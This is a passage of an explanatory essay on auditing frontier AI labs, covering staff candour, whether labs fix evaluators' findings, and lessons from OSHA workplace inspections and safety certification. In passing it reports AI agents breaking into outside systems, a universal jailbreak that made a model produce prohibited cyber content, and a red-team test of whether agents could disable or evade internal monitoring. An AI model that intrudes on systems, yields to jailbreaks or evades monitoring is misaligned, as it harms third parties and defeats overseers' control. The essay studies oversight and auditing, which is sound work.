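As a partial remedy, an auditor could adapt the study's method by running the same test under several identities, including those of ordinary customers, and reporting any differences. The lab would have to allow accounts that don't identify the auditor. The approach would also work only for clues that the auditor can change, since models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

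### Staff who have to decide what to say

Documents show how a company intends to work, and sometimes how it recorded its work. To learn what employees do day to day, an auditor has to interview them, sit in on meetings and watch them follow a process from start to finish. Homewood and colleagues call this "operational" evidence, and an AAL-2 audit depends on it.

Staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or have a financial interest in a model's release. If auditors ask for the company's messages, employees may move their more sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

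A dispute at OpenAI has made this problem more concrete. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what the three had done.

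The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

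The three also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely and disagreeing about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true, because somebody whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something that company policy forbids. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the information was or how anyone mishandled it, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a serious breach or useful candour.

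For future audits, the effect on other employees may matter as much as who was right. An engineer who has read about the dismissals knows that a colleague may have been fired over his dealings with an evaluator, but not what he did wrong. The engineer's safest response is to answer an auditor's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. The auditor might then get every document it asked for and never hear about a problem that nobody wrote down.

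Companies can reduce this fear by telling staff in advance what they may share with auditors and how their confidentiality agreements apply. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Employees still need to know which confidential details they can discuss in an interview with an evaluator. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews that are credibly anonymous. An auditor could also state in its report who chose the interviewees and whether a manager or company lawyer was in the room, so readers can judge how freely people spoke.

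## Whether labs fix what outside evaluators find

A model with a reported fault stays just as dangerous until the lab fixes it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, four researchers tried to measure how often labs respond to such reports. They studied outsiders' tests of models, so their results apply only loosely to audits of commitments. Some audit faults, such as a missing document, are easy to correct, but a dangerous ability may be much harder to remove. A lab also hires its auditor and expects a report, whereas academics often test models uninvited.

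Stephen Casper, the first-named researcher, also worked on the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny.

### What the researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, most of which did not identify anything specific for companies to fix.

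| Group | Findings | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Those that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Those with no qualifying company response | 154 | 86% |

A finding counted among the 211 only if it was an empirical result, reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer, and concerned a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Companies therefore can't reply that the researchers made up the danger, but the count excludes harms that the frameworks ignore.

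The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick findings that companies happened to ignore. But 85% of the adverse findings met those criteria, so the 179 findings probably include some fairly mild ones.

To count, a company's response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the evaluation. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had a response that met all these conditions.

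A finding by the UK AI Security Institute can illustrate the rules, although the researchers may have classified it differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. The jailbreak made the model produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied for the test.

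This is an adverse, empirical finding about a named model. Cyberattacks are among the hazards in OpenAI's framework, and an attack that works so broadly would probably count as a significant risk, so the finding would be among the 179.

The next step is to look for a response. In the playbook, OpenAI credits the institute and draws a lesson about how evaluators should test safeguards, but it doesn't mention a repair, so the playbook wouldn't count as a response. The finding would be one of the 25 if OpenAI announced a new filter in another document and credited the institute, but one of the 154 if it built the same filter without announcing it.

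### What policymakers did with the findings

The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers. They documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Governments had few relevant powers for most of this period. The European Commission, for example, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in the last month the study covers. The result is still a problem for people who value outside checks mainly as a source of information for governments. Policymakers had access to published evidence of hazards that the companies recognise, and almost none of it led to a binding decision.

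### Why 86% is not the share left unfixed

The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to these findings in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The count behind the headline figure misses several kinds of repair, so it doesn't show that labs ignore 86% of serious findings.

A company may fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps because describing the new safeguard would help people get around it, or it may announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may also retrain a model to resist jailbreaks in general, which could address dozens of findings at once without targeting any of them specifically.

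Sometimes only the evaluator reports that a problem was fixed. METR (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one of its staff, David Rein, attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, and METR wrote in March that some "have since been patched". That is decent evidence of repair, but it would count under the study's rules only if Anthropic documented the patches itself.

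Some evaluators now produce assessments mainly for the lab's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its researchers are the main audience for assessments by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but many of the resulting fixes may never be made public.

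The count can also be too generous. A company can announce a mitigation, credit the evaluator and still not solve the problem.

Let $h$ be the share of the 154 findings that companies fixed without leaving a qualifying record, and $w$ the share of the 25 documented responses that didn't work. The share of significant findings left unfixed is then

$$U = \frac{154(1-h) + 25w}{179}$$

If every documented response worked, $U$ would be 86% with no hidden repairs, 43% if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, and about 9% if they had quietly fixed nine-tenths. The study doesn't measure $h$ or $w$, so its results can't show which figure is closest to the truth.

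### Evidence that would narrow the range

Evaluators could better estimate how many of the faults remain by repeating some of the old tests. Suppose they drew 40 of the 154 findings at random, reran the original tests on the companies' current models, and found that 20 of the faults were still there. The share still present among all 154 would then probably be between 35% and 65%, which is a wide range but much narrower than the present one.

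Researchers checking whether a company fixed a reported problem would have to try close variants of each attack as well as the original, because a company can block the exact prompt in a published report without fixing the underlying weakness. They would also need a rule for how to count models the company has since withdrawn. Withdrawal removes the fault, but the company may have withdrawn the model because it had a newer one to sell.

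A retest can show whether a fault is gone, but not whether the company fixed it because of the evaluator. To establish that, a researcher would need to know when the company heard about the fault, when it made the change, and whether its engineers already knew about the fault. An auditor could find this out by comparing evaluators' correspondence with companies' internal records of changes. The comparison would also reveal faults that a company repaired before the evaluator published anything, which a study of published findings can easily miss.

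Until somebody does this work, outsiders can't tell whether a lab fixed a fault without announcing it or never fixed it. A hospital choosing a model can't take unannounced fixes into account, and a careless lab can avoid blame because it might have made some. Companies could solve much of this problem without helping attackers by publishing when they fixed each fault and who found it.

### OpenAI's response to METR

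METR's review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents for misbehaviour is a rare case with a response on the record. It appeared in October 2026, after the period the Belfer Center researchers studied. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They found a number of new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

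OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR said it had not evaluated that claim.

OpenAI credits the review only in general terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes a statement from Reuters' coverage in which OpenAI said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", without linking any repair to a specific finding.

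A week after METR published, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a broader monitoring system. Its four automated layers are, in order, probes that read signals inside the model, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigations. People then respond to the findings. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

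METR probably deserves most credit for patches to weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about, and less for the broader redesign. OpenAI was already expanding the system when METR's testers arrived, and they assessed it only as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI had also had a serious incident of its own. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was restricting what its research systems could connect to and do, because an unreleased model had got into outside systems in a cyber test. The company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

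This response would be hard to classify under the Belfer Center's rules. OpenAI credited the evaluators in public, but the quoted statement contains no specific mitigation. METR published the more specific claim about patches. A strict coder could record no response, even though OpenAI seems to have taken the review seriously, while a lenient one could record a response that no outsider has verified.

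Outsiders can't independently match the faults to the fixes, because METR agreed in advance to publish only a brief account. OpenAI could redact whatever it judged confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion", and METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI had removed. According to Bot Mutiny, even the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted, 38-page version of the report.

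Apollo Research got better terms for its own assessment of OpenAI in November. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what staff tell it in conversation, for example that a patch hadn't worked, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

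OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring. If METR repeats the attacks that worked in the summer, it can find out whether the patches now stop them.

### Deadlines, proof of repair and re-inspection

In older industries, regulators can often do a follow-up check whether or not the company agrees. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

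American rules show how such duties work. The Food and Drug Administration usually gives a company 15 working days to answer a warning letter. It formally closes the matter only after verifying the corrections, usually through another inspection. Employers cited by a federal workplace inspector generally have ten days after the repair deadline to certify that they have removed the hazard. For the most serious violations, they must also send evidence, such as photographs or receipts.

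The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each one addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. AI evaluators can't order fixes either, and nobody has to reply to them. Requiring labs to reply would take little effort, and it would turn many of the 154 cases of silence into either a documented fix or a public refusal.

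The new audit laws contain little of this:

- **Deadlines.** Illinois sets a deadline for publishing the audit but none for repairs, because the auditor's recommendations are optional.
- **Proof of repair.** A developer that ignores a recommendation has nothing to prove, although the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to correct a breach of its own framework.
- **Re-inspection.** The next yearly audit is the closest equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after GPT-5.6, so by the time an auditor returned, a lab could have replaced the faulty model more than once.

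California's voluntary scheme creates no general duty to fix what an auditor finds, though when the state writes its criteria, it could ask approved auditors to check fixes. The White House accord sets a date for companies to hire an auditor but none for fixing what the auditor finds. The European Union has the strongest tools, because its AI Office could request a correction and then run its own evaluation to check whether the correction worked.

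Evaluators can in effect set a deadline for repairs. In software security, someone who finds a flaw often tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, which gives the maker a reason to fix it by then. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes responsible disclosure periods among the protocols for its new evaluators. Such a period puts pressure on a lab only if the evaluator can publish when it ends, even if the lab hasn't finished the repair.

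A fix to a model is also harder to verify than a fix to a machine guard. If the evaluator shares its test and the lab trains the model on it, the model may pass the next time without becoming any safer on slightly different requests. The evaluator would have to withhold some tests and use them when it re-evaluates the model.

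## When workplace inspections reduced injuries

The best evidence that outside checks can reduce harm comes from workplace safety in the United States, where injuries are common enough to count. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, inspects factories, warehouses and nursing homes for hazards. This evidence applies only partly to AI audits, because OSHA's inspectors work for the government and can penalise employers, while AI auditors are private firms paid by the companies they examine.

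Much of the evidence comes from Site-Specific Targeting, a programme that OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014 for workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, describe a typical visit. The inspector arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards, and met managers to discuss violations and the strengths and weaknesses of their safety system. If there were violations, OSHA issued a citation a few weeks later, usually with a fine, which it often reduced if the employer fixed the problem immediately.

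### Why simple comparisons mislead

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than uninspected ones, even though the inspections didn't cause them. This makes the effect of inspections hard to judge, as the economist David Levine explained to a congressional subcommittee in his 2012 testimony, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

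Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit creates the opposite bias. Suppose a factory that averages five serious injuries a year has nine in one year through bad luck, and an inspector visits. The next year it has five again, as it probably would have anyway, but the visit seems to have cut injuries by 44%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually bad years to be followed by more typical ones.

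Inspections can't explain most of the fall in injuries that Li and Singleton (2017) report in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. They compared about 155,000 pairs of injury reports, each pair from one workplace four years apart. Cases serious enough to keep someone off work, restrict their duties or move them to another job fell from an average of 7.3 to 5.7 per 100 full-time workers, or by more than a fifth. Even among workplaces just over the threshold for OSHA's main target list, inspectors had visited fewer than a third. A general improvement in safety may explain part of the drop.

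OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are for employers with good safety records, and OSHA reports that members' injury rates are far below their industry's average. Levine told the subcommittee that this is little evidence that the programmes reduce injuries, because firms need a below-average rate to join and stay. He gave the example of 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programmes' methods, and supposed that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and because only those firms can join, all the members seem to have improved.

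### The record-keeping trap

Many older studies of inspections relied on the injury logs that OSHA requires employers to keep. But inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make employers improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer.

For example, a plant might have 20 injuries a year and record only 10. After an inspection, it has 18 and records them all. Recorded injuries have risen by 80% even though actual injuries have fallen by 10%.

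In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. According to Levine, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Much of that increase almost certainly came from more complete reporting, since the fines would not have made the plants twice as dangerous.

The bias can also make inspections look more effective than they are if an employer hides injuries to avoid another visit. Researchers therefore need either a measure of injuries whose accuracy inspections don't affect or a way to check the logs.

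The same problem could arise at AI labs. If an audit leads a lab to log incidents it had been leaving out, the lab's incident count will rise. A regulator who punished that rise would encourage other labs to keep worse records.

### The California study

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In a *Science* paper, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 controls. They matched each inspected firm with the firm closest in size in the same industry and region. They measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims, since an inspection doesn't change the incentives for recording those.

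Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the controls. These estimates are imprecise, and the data would also fit a fall of only about 2% in injuries or 8% in costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers found no sign that inspections led firms to lose jobs or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 8.8%. The results therefore support the title's claim of "no detectable job loss", but they don't show that inspections had no economic cost.

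The word "randomized" in the title applies only to how Cal/OSHA chose firms to inspect. According to reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor, the researchers didn't know the full list from which the agency had drawn its random sample. They couldn't identify the firms that were eligible but not selected, so they built a control group by matching. Some controls may have been firms that the agency selected but never visited. The reviewers classify the study as nonexperimental and rate its causal evidence "moderate". They also note that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between the groups less likely.

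### The federal lottery

The same researchers next studied OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been picked for inspection. OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces each year and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so they entered the number they could inspect, and software picked that many at random. According to the trial's plan, AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the trial cost only about $153,000 because OSHA had already held the lottery and government agencies and others were already collecting the data.

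In the study's main result, workplaces that OSHA chose by lottery had 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work than the others in the lottery over the inspection year and the next three years, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the study. The result covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The usual cut-off is 5%, and Arnold Ventures calls the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

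The 3% understates what a visit did, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces that OSHA chose. If being chosen matters only when an inspector comes, the whole effect must come from the 80% that had a visit:

$$\frac{3\%}{0.80} \approx 3.8\%$$

Arnold Ventures rounds this to 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. It is still conservative, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the draw at some point in the next three years. Any benefit those workplaces got makes the difference between the groups smaller. A rough correction divides by the difference in inspection rates:

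$$\frac{3\%}{0.80 - 0.24} \approx 5.4\%$$

This is only rough because the two groups had their inspections at different times. Johnson and colleagues give the share of each group that had been visited by the end of each year:

| Years after the lottery | Chosen | Not chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 points |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 points |
| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 points |

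The average difference over these four years is about 50 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.50 gives 6%. But this assumes that a visit has the same effect in every later year, and nobody knows whether it does.

Johnson and colleagues published a higher estimate, concluding that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries. Their follow-up was longer than the one behind the 3% figure, and during it the workplaces OSHA chose by lottery had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than those it didn't choose. The increase from 3.5% to 9% depends on how they modelled which workplaces were inspected and when. The difference between the chosen and unchosen workplaces is small, but it is the most reliable estimate here because it doesn't need such a model.

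An inspection can be worth its cost even if it prevents few injuries. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes Johnson and colleagues, who value the benefit of an inspection at roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it cost OSHA. Arnold Ventures gives a lower figure of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. If a serious injury costs society about $53,500, as the researchers estimate, the benefit would be about $43,000, still more than ten times the $3,400 cost of a visit. Neither ratio includes what employers spent on repairs.

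### Workplaces on either side of a cutoff

Li and Singleton studied the same programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below its cutoff for inspection. In 2004, for example, a workplace went on the primary list if it had more than 15 counted cases per 100 full-time workers. A factory with a rate of 15.1 was probably about as dangerous as one with 14.9, but far more likely to be inspected. Across the years they studied, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points.

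The researchers divided the difference in later injuries by the difference in inspections, as in the lottery arithmetic. An inspection led to about 1.6 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers, or roughly 20% fewer. The effect was clearest in manufacturing, although the average effect there wasn't statistically significant when they analysed that industry separately. They found little effect in health services.

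This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff that had a visit because they crossed it, so it may differ from the average across the whole list. When Johnson and colleagues applied a similar method to serious injuries, they also got about 22%, more than twice their average from the lottery.

The studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts. In the published version of their paper, Li and Singleton (2019) found fewer injuries in the calendar year after the inspection cycle and no effect in later years. The California firms seemed to stay safer for five years. If Li and Singleton are right, regulators have to repeat inspections to sustain the benefit.

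### The older studies that found nothing

Levine lists three careful studies, two from 1979 and one from 1991, that found no relation between inspections and injuries. Some early researchers compared workplaces inspected early in the year with those inspected late, because the first group had more time to improve before the annual injury count. Li and Singleton explain that this method probably understates the benefit, since the workplaces that inspectors visited first tended to have more accidents.

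Bias may not explain all the null results. A consultancy that used the cutoff method on data collected in 2007 found a small, statistically insignificant effect, and Li and Singleton got a similar result when they restricted their data to that year. The review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, the reverse of Li and Singleton's pattern. The review rates the evidence as low to very low quality.

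Government inspections of hazardous workplaces probably prevent some injuries in most cases. The reduction is probably below 10% for the average workplace on OSHA's list, and it varies a good deal with the place, the period and what the inspector does.

### Fines and orders to repair

Workplace inspections that end in a penalty have generally been followed by larger drops in injuries. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) found that injury claims at Pennsylvania manufacturers fell by 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty, while inspections without one had little effect.

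The benefit has varied over time. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* estimates that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. Haviland and colleagues think the effect then increased again. Inspectors imposed penalties throughout, so a penalty alone doesn't guarantee fewer injuries.

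The effect of fines is also hard to isolate, because inspectors fine workplaces where something is wrong, and those workplaces had more to repair in the first place. They might have improved just as much after a firm order without a fine.

Li and Singleton estimate 1.6 fewer cases per inspection, 2.2 fewer per inspection with a citation and 2.5 fewer per inspection with a penalty. In the same analysis, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22 percentage points and the chance of a penalty by only 15. The penalty estimate is bound to be larger because it divides the same fall in injuries by 0.15 instead of 0.22. This calculation assumes that inspections without penalties have no effect on injuries, so it can't test whether they have one.

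*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. But OHS Canada, a trade magazine, reports that the review counted orders to fix something as penalties, along with fines, and that orders alone were effective.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* similarly reports that inspections with orders reduced injuries more than those without, and that penalties helped only when they were high. It also says some employers may respond to an inspector's letter without any order or fine. In two of the studies it covers, managers were more likely to adopt safety measures if the inspection included a follow-up consultation with them.

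*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar inspected plants that it didn't fine. Plants fined less than $100 per worker increased employment by about 5% relative to the unfined plants and were less likely to close. At plants fined more than that, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%. The size of the fine may partly reflect how expensive the repair is. Because the effects differed between plants, the average result in California could hide gains at some firms and losses at others.

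Watson's explanation is that managers overlook some safety measures that would pay for themselves. Employers can often protect construction workers from lead just by laundering their clothes, while protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride takes air filtration and medical monitoring. OSHA's average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride. An employer may adopt a cheap measure as soon as an inspector mentions it, but may need the threat of a serious penalty before adopting an expensive one.

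### Does the threat of a visit help?

Supporters of AI audits hope that labs will improve because they expect an audit. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect among workplaces that didn't get the inspection. Workplaces just above a cutoff were about 30 percentage points more likely to get one than those just below it. But among uninspected workplaces, injuries the following year were about the same on both sides of the cutoff.

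OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs changed from year to year, so managers could hardly have predicted their risk of inspection. Because people don't respond to a threat they don't know about, this evidence doesn't show that deterrence fails.

OSHA sent a letter to workplaces whose injury rates were high by national standards, including many whose rates were too low for its target lists. Li and Singleton found no measurable improvement among workplaces just over the threshold for getting the letter. This is weak evidence against the view that information alone changes behaviour, although employers learned from the letter only that they had a problem, and an inspector would have told them what to fix.

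### Choosing where to go

OSHA and its state partners can inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so they have to choose which ones to visit. Site-Specific Targeting relied on the injury rate from two years earlier, which could reflect one unlucky year. Injury rates tend to fall after such a year without any inspection. This regression to the mean can mislead researchers about the effect of inspections, and it also means that some visits are wasted on workplaces where the rate has already fallen.

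Johnson and colleagues estimated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of visits but chosen differently:

| Workplaces OSHA could have chosen | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Those with the most injuries in the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Those that a machine-learning model expected to have the most injuries | 2.1 times |
| Those where a model expected an inspection to help most | 2.2 times |

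*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that better targeting of inspections could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over the decade studied. The simplest targeting rule, based on a four-year average, would have achieved most of that gain. According to Conversable Economist, the rule's simplicity is an advantage because a regulator can explain an average to an employer more easily than a machine-learning model.

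These are simulations, and OSHA hasn't tried the new rules. The researchers checked that their model predicted injuries about equally well at workplaces outside the lottery, but they couldn't check its predictions of how much a visit would help, since nobody can observe the same workplace with and without one.

### Sister sites and neighbours

An inspection can also reduce injuries at sites the inspector never visits. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used the lottery to measure this. In the four years after an inspection, the company's other sites had a 2.2% lower rate of serious injuries, and those in the same OSHA region had a 7.7% lower rate.

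Companies had a practical reason to apply what they learned from an inspection at one site to their other sites. OSHA can record a violation as a "repeat" if it cited another of the company's sites for breaking the same standard within the previous three years. From 2003, finding a grave hazard at one site could also move a company's other sites up the inspection list.

The researchers detected no such benefit at other companies, even those in the same industry and postcode. The estimated improvement was small and could easily be due to chance.

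### Which of these ingredients AI labs face

The AI measures share some features that seem to help in workplaces. An Illinois auditor will have to explain any material deviations from the company's framework, which gives managers more specific problems to fix than OSHA's warning letter did. Evaluators who work inside a lab can also discuss problems with the staff responsible, much as inspectors do in a consultation.

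AI oversight mostly lacks the power to order repairs. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to having it, while a private certifier can at most withhold a certificate. Illinois law provides for fines, but a company might face no penalty for a dangerous practice that its own framework allows.

The fines aren't trivial by OSHA's standards. For a lab with 2,000 employees, the $1 million maximum for a first violation would be $500 per worker, five times Watson's dividing line between low and high fines. That might be enough to get a lab to turn on logging or restrict access to a model's files, but it is unlikely to persuade a lab to delay a major release if the delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Audits without stronger powers may therefore lead labs to adopt inexpensive measures, comparable to laundering work clothes, and leave in place the hazards that are expensive to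 fix.

OSHA's inspectors also arrived unannounced, and employers had no say in who came. AI labs will choose their auditors and know roughly when to expect them, so the OSHA research can't show whether labs would use the advance notice to make real improvements or just to look better for the audit.

Choosing which companies to audit is less of a problem in AI, because there are few enough large developers to audit them all. It is harder to choose which models, safeguards and internal systems to examine at each one. OSHA could use years of injury counts to decide which workplaces to inspect. AI auditors have no comparable record and would have to rely on near misses, earlier findings and what staff tell them.

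Workplace inspections differ from AI audits most in what the inspector checks. OSHA enforces nearly 1,000 standards, many of which require specific protections, such as a guard on a dangerous machine. Engineers know how a guard prevents injuries, so an inspector who orders one can be fairly confident it will help. AI labs write their own frameworks, and nobody has comparable experience of which safeguards prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Giving AI auditors an inspector's powers would therefore help most with problems that have a known fix, such as an unprotected server or an unmonitored training run.

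If AI follows the workplace pattern, a repair to one model could spread to the same lab's other models, especially where a second violation carries a higher penalty, as it does in Illinois. Rival labs probably wouldn't copy the repair unprompted, since the OSHA studies found no clear sign of safety improvements spreading from one company to another. Supporters of audits nonetheless hope that auditors who work with several labs will carry good practices between them.

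## When certificates and audit records diverged from safety

A company that wants outsiders to trust its workplace safety can hire a private firm to certify how it manages safety. This is the closest match in workplace safety to a voluntary audit of an AI lab's framework, because the company decides whether to take part, picks and pays the certifier, and earns the certificate mainly for having the right procedures. Most of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard that took effect in 1999. Its successor, ISO 45001, is the world's third most popular standard for management systems, according to *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024).

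### What a certificate covers

OHSAS 18001 requires a company to adopt a safety policy, set goals and build procedures for meeting them, but it doesn't set a maximum injury rate. A speaker on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certification company LRQA, points out that the standard requires no particular level of safety performance.

*Certification of OHS management in a Nordic context* (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, 2009) traces this to ISO 9001, the quality standard on which OHSAS 18001 is modelled. Under ISO 9001, a manufacturer decides how good its products will be, and the certifier checks that it can deliver. One supplier might promise that 90% of its parts will meet the specification and another 99.9%. Both can hold a certificate, and customers choose between them. But few customers know or ask how safely a supplier's staff work, so a company that sets low safety targets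 faces much less market pressure than one that sets low quality targets.

The safety standard requires organizations to obey the law and keep improving. Beyond that, managers largely set their own goals, much as an AI lab does when it writes its own thresholds.

Certifiers can also miss breaches of the law. In October 2009, a Danish worker lost his hand in an unguarded machine, a few weeks after his employer got its certificate. The certifier's auditors hadn't noticed that the company's safety system failed to ensure basic protection. Kåre Hendriksen and colleagues write that there are many similar cases, though they give no count. Hendriksen used to assess certifiers for Denmark's accreditation authority.

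Outsiders can rarely tell a thorough certification audit from a careless one, because certifiers have to keep what they learn about a client confidential. The public can see that a company is certified and can read its safety policy, but can't read the auditor's findings. Illinois will require AI developers to be more open than this.

### The workplaces that seek certificates

Viswanathan and colleagues combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect.

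Certified workplaces also seem to have become safer after certification. The researchers matched them with uncertified workplaces that had seemed about equally likely to seek the certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Cases in which the employer had to restrict a worker's duties or move them to another job fell by 24%.

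This method can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe. If a new manager who cares about safety buys the certificate and also replaces the old machines, the estimated effect of the certificate will include the effect of the new machines.

Selection can even make a useless programme look effective. In Levine's example, 100 firms each average ten injuries a year, the same as their industry, and the actual number varies by luck. Only firms whose injuries happen to fall may join the programme. In the year that decides admission, about 46 firms will have nine injuries or fewer. Those 46 will average 7.3 injuries, so comparing them with their own past will show a 27% improvement.

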